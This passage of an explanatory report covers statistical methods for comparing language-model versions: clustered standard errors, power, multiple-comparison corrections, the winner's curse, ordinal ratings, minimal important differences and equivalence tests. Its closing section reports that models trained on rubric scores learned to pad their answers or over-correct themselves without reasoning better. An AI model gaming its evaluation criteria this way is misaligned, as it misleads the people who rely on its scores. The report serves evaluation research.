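With five prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the last factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, to 1.26, and the 200 prompts give about as much precision as 91 independent ones.

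| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1.50 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| Paired | 0.85 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| Paired, allowing for topics | 1.26 | −0.5 to 4.5 |

If every topic has the same number of prompts, the developer can average the five differences in each topic and calculate a standard error from the 40 averages, without estimating the correlation.

This correction assumes that the 40 topics represent a larger set. If the assistant would only handle these 40, the variation between topics would not be noise, and the interval would be 0.6 to 3.4. So the scores are good evidence that B is better on these topics, but weak evidence that it is better in general.

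Miller used real results from Anthropic's models to measure the effect of related questions. The results came from DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
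| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. That figure applies to a single model's score. The correction to a paired difference may be smaller, because the effect of a passage that is hard for both models partly cancels out, but it can still change conclusions. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models on Indian financial regulations. In a paired test, 36 of 66 pairs of models differed significantly, but only 29 did after allowing for related questions.

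### How large a gain the study could detect

Even if the interval includes zero, B may still be better than A, because the study may have been too small to detect the gain. *Power* is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when there is a true difference of a given size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that the study can detect with a chosen power, conventionally 80%.

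To be significant, the measured gain has to reach 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × 1.26 = 3.5 points

If B's true gain is 2 points, a study of this size has only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A measured gain has to reach about 2.5 points to be significant, so any significant gain would be an overestimate, and such gains would average 3.3 points.

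The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of topics, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 40 × (3.53 / 2)², or 125 topics, with 625 prompts. Writing more prompts on the same 40 topics wouldn't be enough, because the choice of topics would still add random error. Even with unlimited prompts per topic, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.9 points. Using 283 topics with one prompt each would also detect a 2-point difference, with fewer than half as many ratings as the 125-topic design.

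Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the score differences, but its stated assumptions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727. The number of questions a study needs depends on its own variance, which a small pilot can estimate.

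Few evaluators give readers enough information for this calculation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that most human evaluations of language systems lack the detail needed to interpret their results. Khan and Kumar K S (2026) are a recent exception. They warn that the 322 main items in *PolyRoute*, a test of how well models direct customer messages to the right department, can't resolve differences below about four points among the best systems.

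### Averaging repeated answers

Another way to reduce noise is to have each version answer every prompt several times and average the scores. This reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from the developer's choice of prompts.

Wang measured how much pairing and averaging help, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by these amounts for the result to be significant:

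| Analysis | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2% to 4% |

Pairing and averaging work well together because each removes noise that the other leaves. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the models share, but it doesn't cancel their random slips, because those are unrelated. Averaging removes most of the slips. On most of the tests Wang examined, the noise from these slips was larger than the noise from the choice of questions after pairing.

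These differences are thresholds for significance, so a study would detect a true difference of exactly that size only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large, or 3% to 6% with both methods.

The improvement for A and B would probably be smaller. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers and didn't account for related questions. Suppose half of the variance in the differences between A and B comes from random answers and ratings. Collecting and rating four answers per prompt would then lower the minimum detectable effect only from 3.5 to 3.2 points, because most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of topics. The developer would pay for 1,600 rated answers instead of 400, so new topics would be a better use of the money.

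Lowering the models' temperature to make their answers less random is a poor substitute for asking each question several times. Miller points out that a model with a 60% chance of answering a true/false question correctly may then always get it right, while one with a 40% chance may always get it wrong. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the variation between questions, which repetition can't average out. In Miller's example, that variation triples.

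### Small tests and claimed gains in reasoning

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) rechecked claims that new training methods had made small models better at mathematics. Many of the claims relied on tests such as AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition where one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Scores on the smallest tests varied by 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

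The researchers ran each model ten times on the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The table shows averages for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and three versions that other groups trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (R1-Distill) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
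| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the versions of this model they tested, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across tests.

Whether STILL-3's gain is more than noise depends on which sources of noise one counts. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement, but STILL-3's average rose by 6 points on the 2024 problems. That is about 2.6 standard errors, based on the variation between runs, so STILL-3 probably is better at those 30 problems. On the 2025 problems it gained only 1.7 points, well within the noise, so the evidence doesn't support a claim that it is better at mathematics in general.

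Other methods did better. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains when researchers started from models not already trained in reasoning, and models that learned from written solutions improved consistently. One of these, OpenThinker, scored 18 to 19 points higher than its starting model on both competitions, a difference that is easy to detect even with 30 questions.

*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) examines how far evaluators can shrink a large test before it ranks models differently. No method of choosing ten questions put two models in the right order at least 80% of the time when they were less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Ranking models about two points apart often took 250 questions or more, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialised methods.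 With 25 questions, 51% of the pairs among 32 models of similar size were too close to rank reliably.

For a study to put the better model ahead 80% of the time, the true difference has to be only 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for it to find a significant difference that often (80% power). If B really is 2 points better, a repeat of the study on 40 new topics would put it ahead about 94% of the time but significantly ahead only 36% of the time. A developer who has to release one of the two versions, and loses nothing by switching, could reasonably choose B without a significant result, but publishing a claim that B reasons better needs stronger evidence.

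### Testing several qualities

The developer could also compare the versions separately on coherence, calibration, evidence use and actionability, testing each at the 5% level. If the versions are equally good and the four tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Raters' overall impressions tend to affect all four scores, so the tests are probably correlated and the chance is somewhat lower, but still above 5%.

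The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each quality would need a p-value below 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 4, the next with 0.05 / 3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.04 and 0.30, one difference passes Bonferroni and two pass Holm.

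Evaluators have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed and efficiency of their code, applied Holm's correction within declared families of tests, such as the comparisons between the 78 pairs of models on one measure. The developer could make the average score the main test, treat the tests of the four qualities as a family, and write this down before looking at the results.

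Correcting for multiple comparisons can miss real differences. In the study of Indian regulations, the Bonferroni correction reduced the number of significant pairs from 36 to 15 or 16. Even if all 66 pairs had been equal, a 5% threshold would produce only about three false alarms on average, so most of the 36 differences were probably real. The stricter threshold suits someone who wants to rely on each individual result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single model that handles pairing, related questions and any number of systems together.

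### Choosing the best of many

Suppose B is A with a new set of standing instructions, and the developer tried 16 sets and kept the one with the highest score. That set probably scored highest partly because it was good and partly by luck, so its score overstates its quality, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. If all the candidates are equally good,

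expected overstatement = standard error of one candidate's own luck × k

where k is about 1.03 for the best of four candidates and 1.77 for the best of 16. Each candidate's lead over A also contains the luck in A's score, but all the candidates share that, so choosing between them doesn't exploit it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the candidate's own luck made up about half of the error variance. Applied to the standard error of 1.26, this gives 0.89 × 1.77, or 1.6 points. The developer could therefore try 16 sets of instructions that were no better than A's and expect the best one to lead by 1.6 points.

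A test score overstates accuracy more when the test is small and the developer keeps reusing it. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 items not used in the process. With 256 test items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Public rankings have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, found the winner in each sample, and measured how much higher it scored on the sample than on all 500. After rescaling for the sample size, they estimated that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so the typical gain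 was smaller than the estimated error. Thirteen entries were too close together for the test to identify the best.

The simplest remedy is to score A and the chosen version again on new prompts. This removes the bias on average, but the new estimate is also noisy. With 64 new items, Hu and Tang's estimates were typically off by about 6 points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) make better use of a limited number of new items by splitting them many times. In each split, they use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to compute the scores, then average the results across splits.

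### Treating ratings as numbers

These calculations all average ratings from 1 to 5, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, even though we can be sure only of the ratings' order. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether averaging such *ordinal* ratings is legitimate.

Averaging ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, and that assumption can decide which version wins. Suppose half of one version's ratings are 5 and half are 2, for an average of 3.5. The other version gets 4 for 60% of its ratings and 3 for the rest, for an average of 3.6. If a 5 is really worth 6, because raters reserve it for outstanding answers, the first version's average becomes 4.0 and it wins. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ordinal ratings as measurements can produce false alarms, hide real effects and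 even reverse the order of two averages.

One recommended method is an *ordered-probit model*, which assumes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and switch from one level to the next at cut-offs. The model estimates the cut-offs from the data instead of assuming equal spacing, then compares the versions on the continuous scale. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial and software for such models.

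Defenders of averages can reply that the standard error is still correct for the average of the numbers that raters gave. With hundreds of ratings, that average behaves predictably even if single ratings are coarse. An ordinal model also makes its own assumptions, such as the shape of the underlying scale. Averaging several criteria into one score produces finer steps. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reports wide agreement that single ratings shouldn't be treated as measurements, but a long dispute about whether multi-item scales can be. Liddell and Kruschke think that averaging items doesn't solve the problem.

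The developer can often avoid the dispute by comparing, for each criterion, the shares of A's and B's ratings that are 2 or above, 3 or above, 4 or above, and 5. If B's share is at least as high as A's at all four cutoffs, B's average on that criterion is at least as high as A's however the levels are spaced. If B's share is higher at some cutoffs and lower at others, which average is higher depends on the spacing, and the developer should report an ordinal analysis as well.

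Raters could also rank answers instead of scoring them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared the two methods on machine-written summaries and found that ranking was more reliable for coherence but not for repetition, where most summaries got the top score. The coherence scores also show how averaging reduces noise. Individual ratings agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22), but two halves of the data gave very similar results (split-half reliability was 0.96).

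### A bias that all the raters share

Suppose A and B are equally good, but every rater likes B's longer answers and scores them 2 points higher on average. B is then as likely to show a statistically significant lead as if it really were 2 points better.

| Topics, with five prompts each | Standard error | Chance that B leads significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.26 | 36% |
| 125 | 0.71 | 80% |
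| 1,000 | 0.25 | Nearly 100% |

Adding prompts doesn't remove this bias, so the larger studies are more likely to reach the wrong conclusion, and they report it with a narrower interval.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a related problem with relying on one model judge and one wording of its instructions. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. For the safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of its instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using several judges would help much more than rewording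 the instructions, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

A null test can check the statistics but not the raters' preferences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples of answers from the same model, so there is no true difference between them. If the developer did this with A and kept getting significant results, something would be wrong with the intervals. But both samples would have A's style and typical length, so A could pass the test even if raters favoured B for its longer answers.

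## Whether a real difference is large enough to matter

Even if a much larger study confirmed that B is two points better than A, the developer would still have to decide whether that difference justifies replacing A, or telling users that B reasons better.

### Ways to describe the same gain

People often report a gain like this as a percentage, but several different percentages describe the same two points.

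| Description | B's gain |
|---|---|
| Rise in the score from 0 to 100 (70 to 72) | 2.9% |
| Rise in the average rating from 1 to 5 (3.80 to 3.88) | 2.1% |
| Cut in the shortfall from a perfect score (30 to 28) | 6.7% |
| Answers in which one quality would have to rise by one level | 32% |
| Size relative to the spread of scores | 0.13 standard deviations |
| Prompts on which B scores higher | About 57% |

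The first two figures differ only in where the scale starts. Neither means that B's reasoning is 2% or 3% better, because a score of 0 is the lowest rating on the rubric, not a complete absence of reasoning. Cutting the shortfall by 6.7% also doesn't mean making 6.7% fewer mistakes. A gain of the same size cuts the shortfall by a larger percentage near the top of the scale, so a rise from 96 to 98 would halve it.

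The 32% comes from how the developer averages the ratings. Rating one of the four qualities one level higher adds a quarter of a level, or 6.25 points, to an answer's average. If both raters did this for 32% of B's answers, the overall score would rise by two points.

The last two rows compare the gain with how much scores vary. The scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a gain of 2 is 0.13 standard deviations. The differences between B's and A's scores on the same prompt have a standard deviation of 12. If these differences are normally distributed around an average of 2, B scores higher on about 57% of prompts. When B and A answer different prompts, B scores higher only about 54% of the time, because some prompts are harder than others.

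The 57% is probably the easiest of these figures for a user to understand, since 50% would mean no difference. But it doesn't show how much better B's answers are when they are better, or whether anyone would care.

### Detectable differences and important ones

The minimum detectable effect shrinks as the study grows, from 3.5 points with 40 topics to 2 with 125. Collecting more prompts does not change the minimal important difference, because that depends on the people affected.

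The number of topics a study needs depends on the smallest gain users would care about. If they would care about a gain of one point, the developer would need about 500 topics to detect it reliably, but the existing 40 would be enough if they wouldn't care about anything below five points.

Medical researchers face the same problem with questionnaires about health. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, separate the two ideas for a single patient, where the smallest detectable change is one that exceeds the error in the questionnaire:

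standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The formula includes √2 because the before and after scores both contain error. With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 7.5 points and the smallest detectable change is about 21. So if the developer compared just one answer from each version, a gap of 20 points could easily be rating error. Averages over hundreds of answers are much more precise, but a precisely measured gap can still be too small to matter.

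### How medicine sets the threshold

The usual medical definition of a minimal important difference is "the smallest change in an outcome that a patient would identify as important". Ousmen, Touraine and colleagues (2018) quote it in *Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference*, a review of 46 cancer studies. Researchers estimate this difference in two main ways.

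An *anchor-based* method compares the score with an outside sign of change, often the patient's own opinion. Kawahara, Taira and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients*, used data from 154 patients who filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The patients also chose one of seven options to describe how their health had changed since treatment began. The researchers averaged the change in score among patients whose answer was one step from "unchanged", then subtracted the average change among those who answered "unchanged". They made similar estimates using questions about daily function and worries, and doctors' assessments of how active patients were.

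A *distribution-based* method uses only the spread of scores. The most common rule sets the threshold at half a standard deviation. In the cancer review, 36 of the 40 studies that used a distribution-based method applied this rule. The table shows both kinds of result for three parts of the breast cancer questionnaire.

| What patients rated | Improvement, by anchor | Deterioration, by anchor | Half a standard deviation |
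|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of life | 9 points | 10 points | 11.0 points |
| Physical function | 7 points | 9 points | 9.3 points |
| Work and daily activities | 15 points | 17 points | 13.7 points |

The anchor-based thresholds for comparing improvement between groups of patients were lower, at 5 to 11 points. B's two-point lead is smaller than any of these, but that is weak evidence that the lead is too small to matter, because a point on a cancer questionnaire isn't comparable to a point on a reasoning rubric.

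Half a standard deviation doesn't measure what people value, because it depends only on the spread of scores. For A and B, this rule needs no extra data and gives 7.5 points, which is similar to the other method's figure. But if careless raters added enough noise to raise the standard deviation from 15 to 20, the rule would raise the "important" difference from 7.5 points to 10, although users' needs hadn't changed. Adding some very easy and very hard prompts would have the same effect.

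De Vet and colleagues prefer anchors for this reason. An earlier review found that important differences were close to half a standard deviation in 38 studies, and explained this by the limits of people's ability to tell things apart. De Vet and colleagues reply that the smallest change people can detect may be well below the smallest change that matters.

Anchors have weaknesses too. The threshold was about one standard error of measurement when researchers counted a slight change as important, and about 2.5 when they required a moderate or large improvement. Patients with worse back problems needed a bigger change to consider it important, and doctors and patients may disagree about which changes are important. Many studies also have too little data. In 16 of the 43 anchor-based studies in the cancer review, the smallest patient group had 20 people or fewer. Some researchers therefore recommend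 giving a range instead of one figure.

De Vet and colleagues also point out a gap in the logic of most anchors. These anchors usually measure how much something has changed, but a patient can notice a slight change without considering it important.

### An anchor for A and B

The developer could ask people with a real decision to make to read unlabeled answers from A and B to the same question. Each person would say whether one answer was much better, a little better or no better, and whether the difference would affect what they did. With the second question, the developer wouldn't have to infer from people's preferences that the difference matters.

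Suppose that when people call one answer a little better and say the difference would affect them, that answer scores 11 points higher on average. Suppose also that when they see no real difference, B's answer scores 2 points higher. Subtracting 2 from 11 gives a threshold of 9 points for one answer.

Switching from A to B could help on some prompts even though B's average lead is below this threshold, because the difference varies from prompt to prompt. If the differences are normally distributed, B is at least 9 points ahead on 28% of prompts and A is at least 9 points ahead on 18%. On the other 54%, users would probably see little difference. Rating errors inflate the first two shares, but these shares still give a better idea of what switching would do than the average does.

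### Score gaps and human judgements in translation

This approach is most developed in machine translation. Researchers rely on automatic scores, and for years the standard one was BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how large the gap between two systems' scores has to be before people agree which system is better.

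One study used scores and human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. It sorted the pairs by the size of the score gap and, for each gap size, took the 300 closest pairs and counted how often people rated the higher-scoring system better. People agreed with the score 70% of the time when the gap was about 1.3 BLEU points, and 80% of the time when it was about 3.5. The study then fitted a smooth curve to these noisy results and used it to compare different scores.

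| Score | Gap for 70% agreement | Gap for 80% | Gap for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never reached |
| chrF, which compares sequences of characters | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22, a trained model | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

For BLEU, 80% agreement corresponds to 2.34 points on the curve but about 3.5 in the raw data, so the thresholds are uncertain. The differences between rows are still large, and a one-point lead is strong evidence on COMET-22 but weak evidence on BLEU.

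How reliable a gap is also depends on how the two systems are related. A lead of two BLEU points matched people's preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, close to chance, when different teams had built them. A small lead for B may therefore deserve more trust if B is a revision of A than if A is a competitor's assistant.

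Kocmi and colleagues also show why statistical significance can't replace these thresholds. As they added sentences to a test, the gap between two systems stayed roughly constant while the p-value kept falling. Collecting more data can be enough to make a p-value small, but it doesn't change the agreement rate for a gap of a given size in the same way.

However, these thresholds concern which system is better, not how much the difference matters. People could agree 90% of the time that one system is better and still not care which one they use.

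They also don't transfer to rubric scores. The developer could try to build a similar table from past versions of the assistant, but ten versions make only 45 pairs, compared with the 300 used for each point on the BLEU curve. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is more practical. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) describes how to turn such choices into a scale on which a one-unit difference means that 75% of people choose the better item. If users preferred B's answer 57% of the time, B would lead by about a quarter of a unit, a figure that, unlike "two points", has a meaning outside the rubric.

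### Equivalence tests

To show that any difference between two versions is negligible, the developer first has to choose a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. A non-significant result alone doesn't show that the versions are equally good.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) uses an invented trial of a reading app to show that a real difference may be too small to matter. Before the trial, a school district decides that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the cost. In one version, 100 pupils use the app, 100 don't, and the app's users score 0.30 standard deviations higher. In another, there are 10,000 pupils in each group and the gain is 0.03. Both results have a p-value of 0.034. The small trial's 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the gain could be trivial or large. The large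 trial shows that the gain is real but too small to justify the cost.

The standard *equivalence test* consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out B being better by the margin or more, and the other checks whether they rule out B being worse by that much. If both are significant at the 5% level, the versions count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

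With a margin of 3 points, A and B count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between −3 and 3. After allowing for related prompts, the standard error is 1.26, so the interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 1.26, or −0.1 to 4.1. It extends past 3, so the study hasn't shown equivalence. The 95% interval includes zero, so the study hasn't shown a difference either.

With 200 topics, the standard error would fall to 0.56 and the study could give clearer answers.

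| Topics | B's measured lead | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.1 | Undecided |
| 200 | 0.0 | −0.9 to 0.9 | Equivalent |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 | B is better, but by too little to matter |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.4 | B is better, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 200 | 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.9 | B is better by enough to matter |

In the third row, B is significantly better than A and also equivalent to it. Both results can hold because the significance test checks for any difference, while the equivalence test checks whether the difference is negligible.

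### How two studies chose their margins

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so the reasons for choosing that margin matter as much as the calculation. Two 2026 studies of human ratings illustrate the choice.

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators rate translations into Korean from 0 to 100. Some documents came from one translation system, while others mixed sentences from several, which made the style inconsistent. The researchers tested whether the two kinds of document got equivalent scores.

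*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with GPT-4o mini at adjusting sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated the results for 30 requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Translation study | Listening test |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3 points out of 100 | 0.25 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
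| Margin on a scale of 0 to 100 | 3 | 6.25 |
| Margin in standard deviations | About 0.2 | About 0.28 |
| Justification | A small share of the spread, and below typical disagreement between raters | Stricter than half a standard deviation |
| Measured difference | 1.00 | 0.115 |
| 90% interval | −0.04 to 2.05 | 0.002 to 0.229 |
| Result | Equivalent | Equivalent |

Both studies based their margins on the spread of scores, not on what readers or listeners consider important. A different margin could have changed the second result, because the interval reaches 0.229 and would not have fit within a margin of 0.2. The margin also determines the result for A and B, where the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1. The comparison is undecided with the translation study's margin, but the versions count as equivalent with a margin of 6.25 points.

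Kim and colleagues also tested margins of 5 and 7 points and reached the same conclusion. But even their strictest margin, 3 points, was large compared with the differences between systems. In their ranking of nine systems and a human translator by average score on the ordinary documents, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours were smaller than 3 points. A 3-point margin suits testing whether mixing systems has a large effect on scores, but most of the differences that people compare systems to find would count as negligible under it.

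Their study also shows that texts with equivalent scores aren't necessarily equivalent. When other raters saw matched passages side by side and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator, they picked correctly 87.3% of the time. Readers could see the difference, but the scores for each sentence or paragraph didn't reflect it. Even if A and B were equivalent on the developer's rubric, users might still have good reasons to prefer one.

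### Small gains that matter

An average hides rare events, which may be the ones that matter most. B's two-point lead could come from four of the 200 answers rising from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed the same. If those four had told people to take a dangerous dose of medicine, B would clearly be the better version, even though 98% of users would see no improvement. An anchor based on typical users' impressions would not reflect this benefit, so the developer should count serious errors separately.

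Small gains also add up. Five improvements of two points each would total ten points, which many users would notice. A team that rejected every change below its minimal important difference would miss that improvement.

A series of equivalence tests can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each new version is two points worse than the one before, and each passes as equivalent because the margin is three points. After five new versions, quality has fallen by ten points even though every version passed. Comparing each new version with a fixed old one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

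Whether a difference is large enough to matter also depends on how the assistant is used. As the results on consistency across variants showed, a small gap on single answers can become a large one when a task needs many correct answers in a row. The money and effort needed to switch matter too, and if switching takes neither, even a tiny gain is worth having.

### Gains that hide losses

The average can also rise while the worst answers get worse. If 190 of B's answers each gain 4 points and the other 10 each lose 36, perhaps falling from 50 to 14, the average still rises by 2 points. For someone asking about a mortgage, slightly better answers in 19 cases out of 20 may not make up for one bad answer.

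The developer can check this by comparing how many answers from each version score below a minimum, such as 40, and by reading the answers whose scores dropped most. With only 200 answers, a change in the number of very bad ones will often be too small to distinguish from chance, so the developer may need extra prompts on risky subjects.

A gain can also come from the qualities that matter least. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, the study of Korean essays, found that the models' total was 18.35 points higher than the students'. Two formal criteria on which the models had nearly full marks accounted for 44.7% of that gap, or about 8 points. The three readers' average was also far more reliable for the total (an intraclass correlation of 0.821) than for natural phrasing (0.231) or creative content (0.405). Someone who saw only the total would therefore have a fairly reliable score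 but learn little about the qualities on which the readers disagreed.

### Whether better-rated reasoning leads to better results

All these thresholds are meaningful only if a higher score reflects something useful. The most direct way to check is to test whether answers with better-rated reasoning are correct more often.

Forecasting is a good test case because people write down their reasons and the outcome later becomes known. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts from a 2011–2015 tournament on world politics and economics. GPT-4o scored the explanation for each forecast from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as using statistics about past events, oversimplifying or being extremely confident. The researchers dropped ten patterns that rarely appeared and combined the other 50 into one score, with weights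 chosen to predict accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, relative to other forecasters' recent forecasts on the same question.

People had also rated the quality of some explanations during the tournament. The table shows how strongly each kind of rating correlated with accuracy.

| Rating | One forecast | A forecaster's whole season |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern score, all explanations | 0.19 | 0.51 |
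| Pattern score, explanations that people rated | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| People's ratings, same explanations | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Forecasts with better-rated reasoning tended to be better, but the relation was weak for any one forecast. Luck accounts for part of that weakness, and averaging over a season removes much of the luck.

People's ratings did worse partly because people tended to rate longer explanations higher. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of word count, although longer explanations weren't linked to more accurate forecasts. The comparison favours the pattern score, since the researchers fitted its weights to accuracy and didn't do the same for the human ratings. In a second set of forecasts, made after GPT-4o's training data ended, the pattern score still had correlations of 0.16 and 0.46. People's ratings of helpfulness in that set predicted the accuracy of single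 forecasts about as well as the pattern score did, but were much weaker at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

Based on these figures, a small gain in the rating might improve accuracy very little. If the relation between the two were the same for A and B and were entirely causal, a gain of 0.13 standard deviations in the rating would improve the accuracy of one forecast by 0.13 × 0.19, or about a fortieth of a standard deviation. With people's ratings, the improvement would be about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Both assumptions are generous, because forecasters who explain themselves well may also know more about the subject, and teaching someone else to write the same way wouldn't give them that knowledge.

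The relation was also far from linear. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score. Accuracy relative to other forecasters rose by 0.09 on the Brier scale between the lowest group and the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Bad reasoning was a useful warning sign, but forecasts with excellent reasoning were hardly more accurate than those with fair reasoning. For whole seasons the gains were more even (0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, on a different scale), though the largest was still in the lowest third.

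If the same holds for assistants, the value of B's two-point lead depends on which answers improved. Raising poor answers to a fair standard could make them noticeably more reliable, while improving good ones might only raise the score. The developer could sort the prompts by how well earlier versions of the assistant did on them and report B's lead for the bottom, middle and top thirds. Sorting by A's scores would be misleading, because some of its lowest scores are low by chance, and B would seem to improve on them even if it were no better.

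Some evidence also comes from language models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a language model to score forecasting models on five aspects of their reasoning, including how they chose sources and whether the prediction followed from the argument. Human raters checked 170 of the predictions without seeing which model had made them. The models that fell well behind GPT-5 in combining evidence, and in matching the prediction to the reasoning, also predicted less accurately. But models differ in many other ways, so comparing a handful of them can't show that the reasoning caused the difference in accuracy.

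*WorldReasoner* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It scores reasoning and evidence separately from the forecast, then compares each model's scores on its correct and incorrect forecasts. After the researchers removed questions whose outcomes a model might already have known, too few remained for firm conclusions, and they call the results for individual models exploratory.

Outside forecasting, the link is harder to test. For example, people learned more from health leaflets that scored well for actionability, but nobody checked whether they followed the advice.

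### Tuning to the rubric

A score becomes a worse guide to quality once somebody tries to raise it. If the developer chose B's training data or instructions because they scored well on this rubric, B may have learned to meet the rubric's criteria, with or without learning to reason better.

Training on rubric scores led Liu and colleagues' model to pad its answers and Xie and colleagues' model to correct itself far more often, but neither change is evidence of better reasoning.

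The forecasting results could fail in the same way. The patterns predicted accuracy among people who weren't trying to display them. A model rewarded for mentioning past frequencies could mention one in every answer without using it in the forecast, and the pattern would then no longer predict accuracy.

Tuning a model to a rubric isn't always harmful. If the rubric gives credit for stating the early repayment fee and B has learned to state it, borrowers benefit even if B learned this only to score well. Teaching to an exam does no harm if the exam covers what pupils need to know. But no rubric covers everything, and tuning tends to make answers worse in the ways the rubric doesn't measure.

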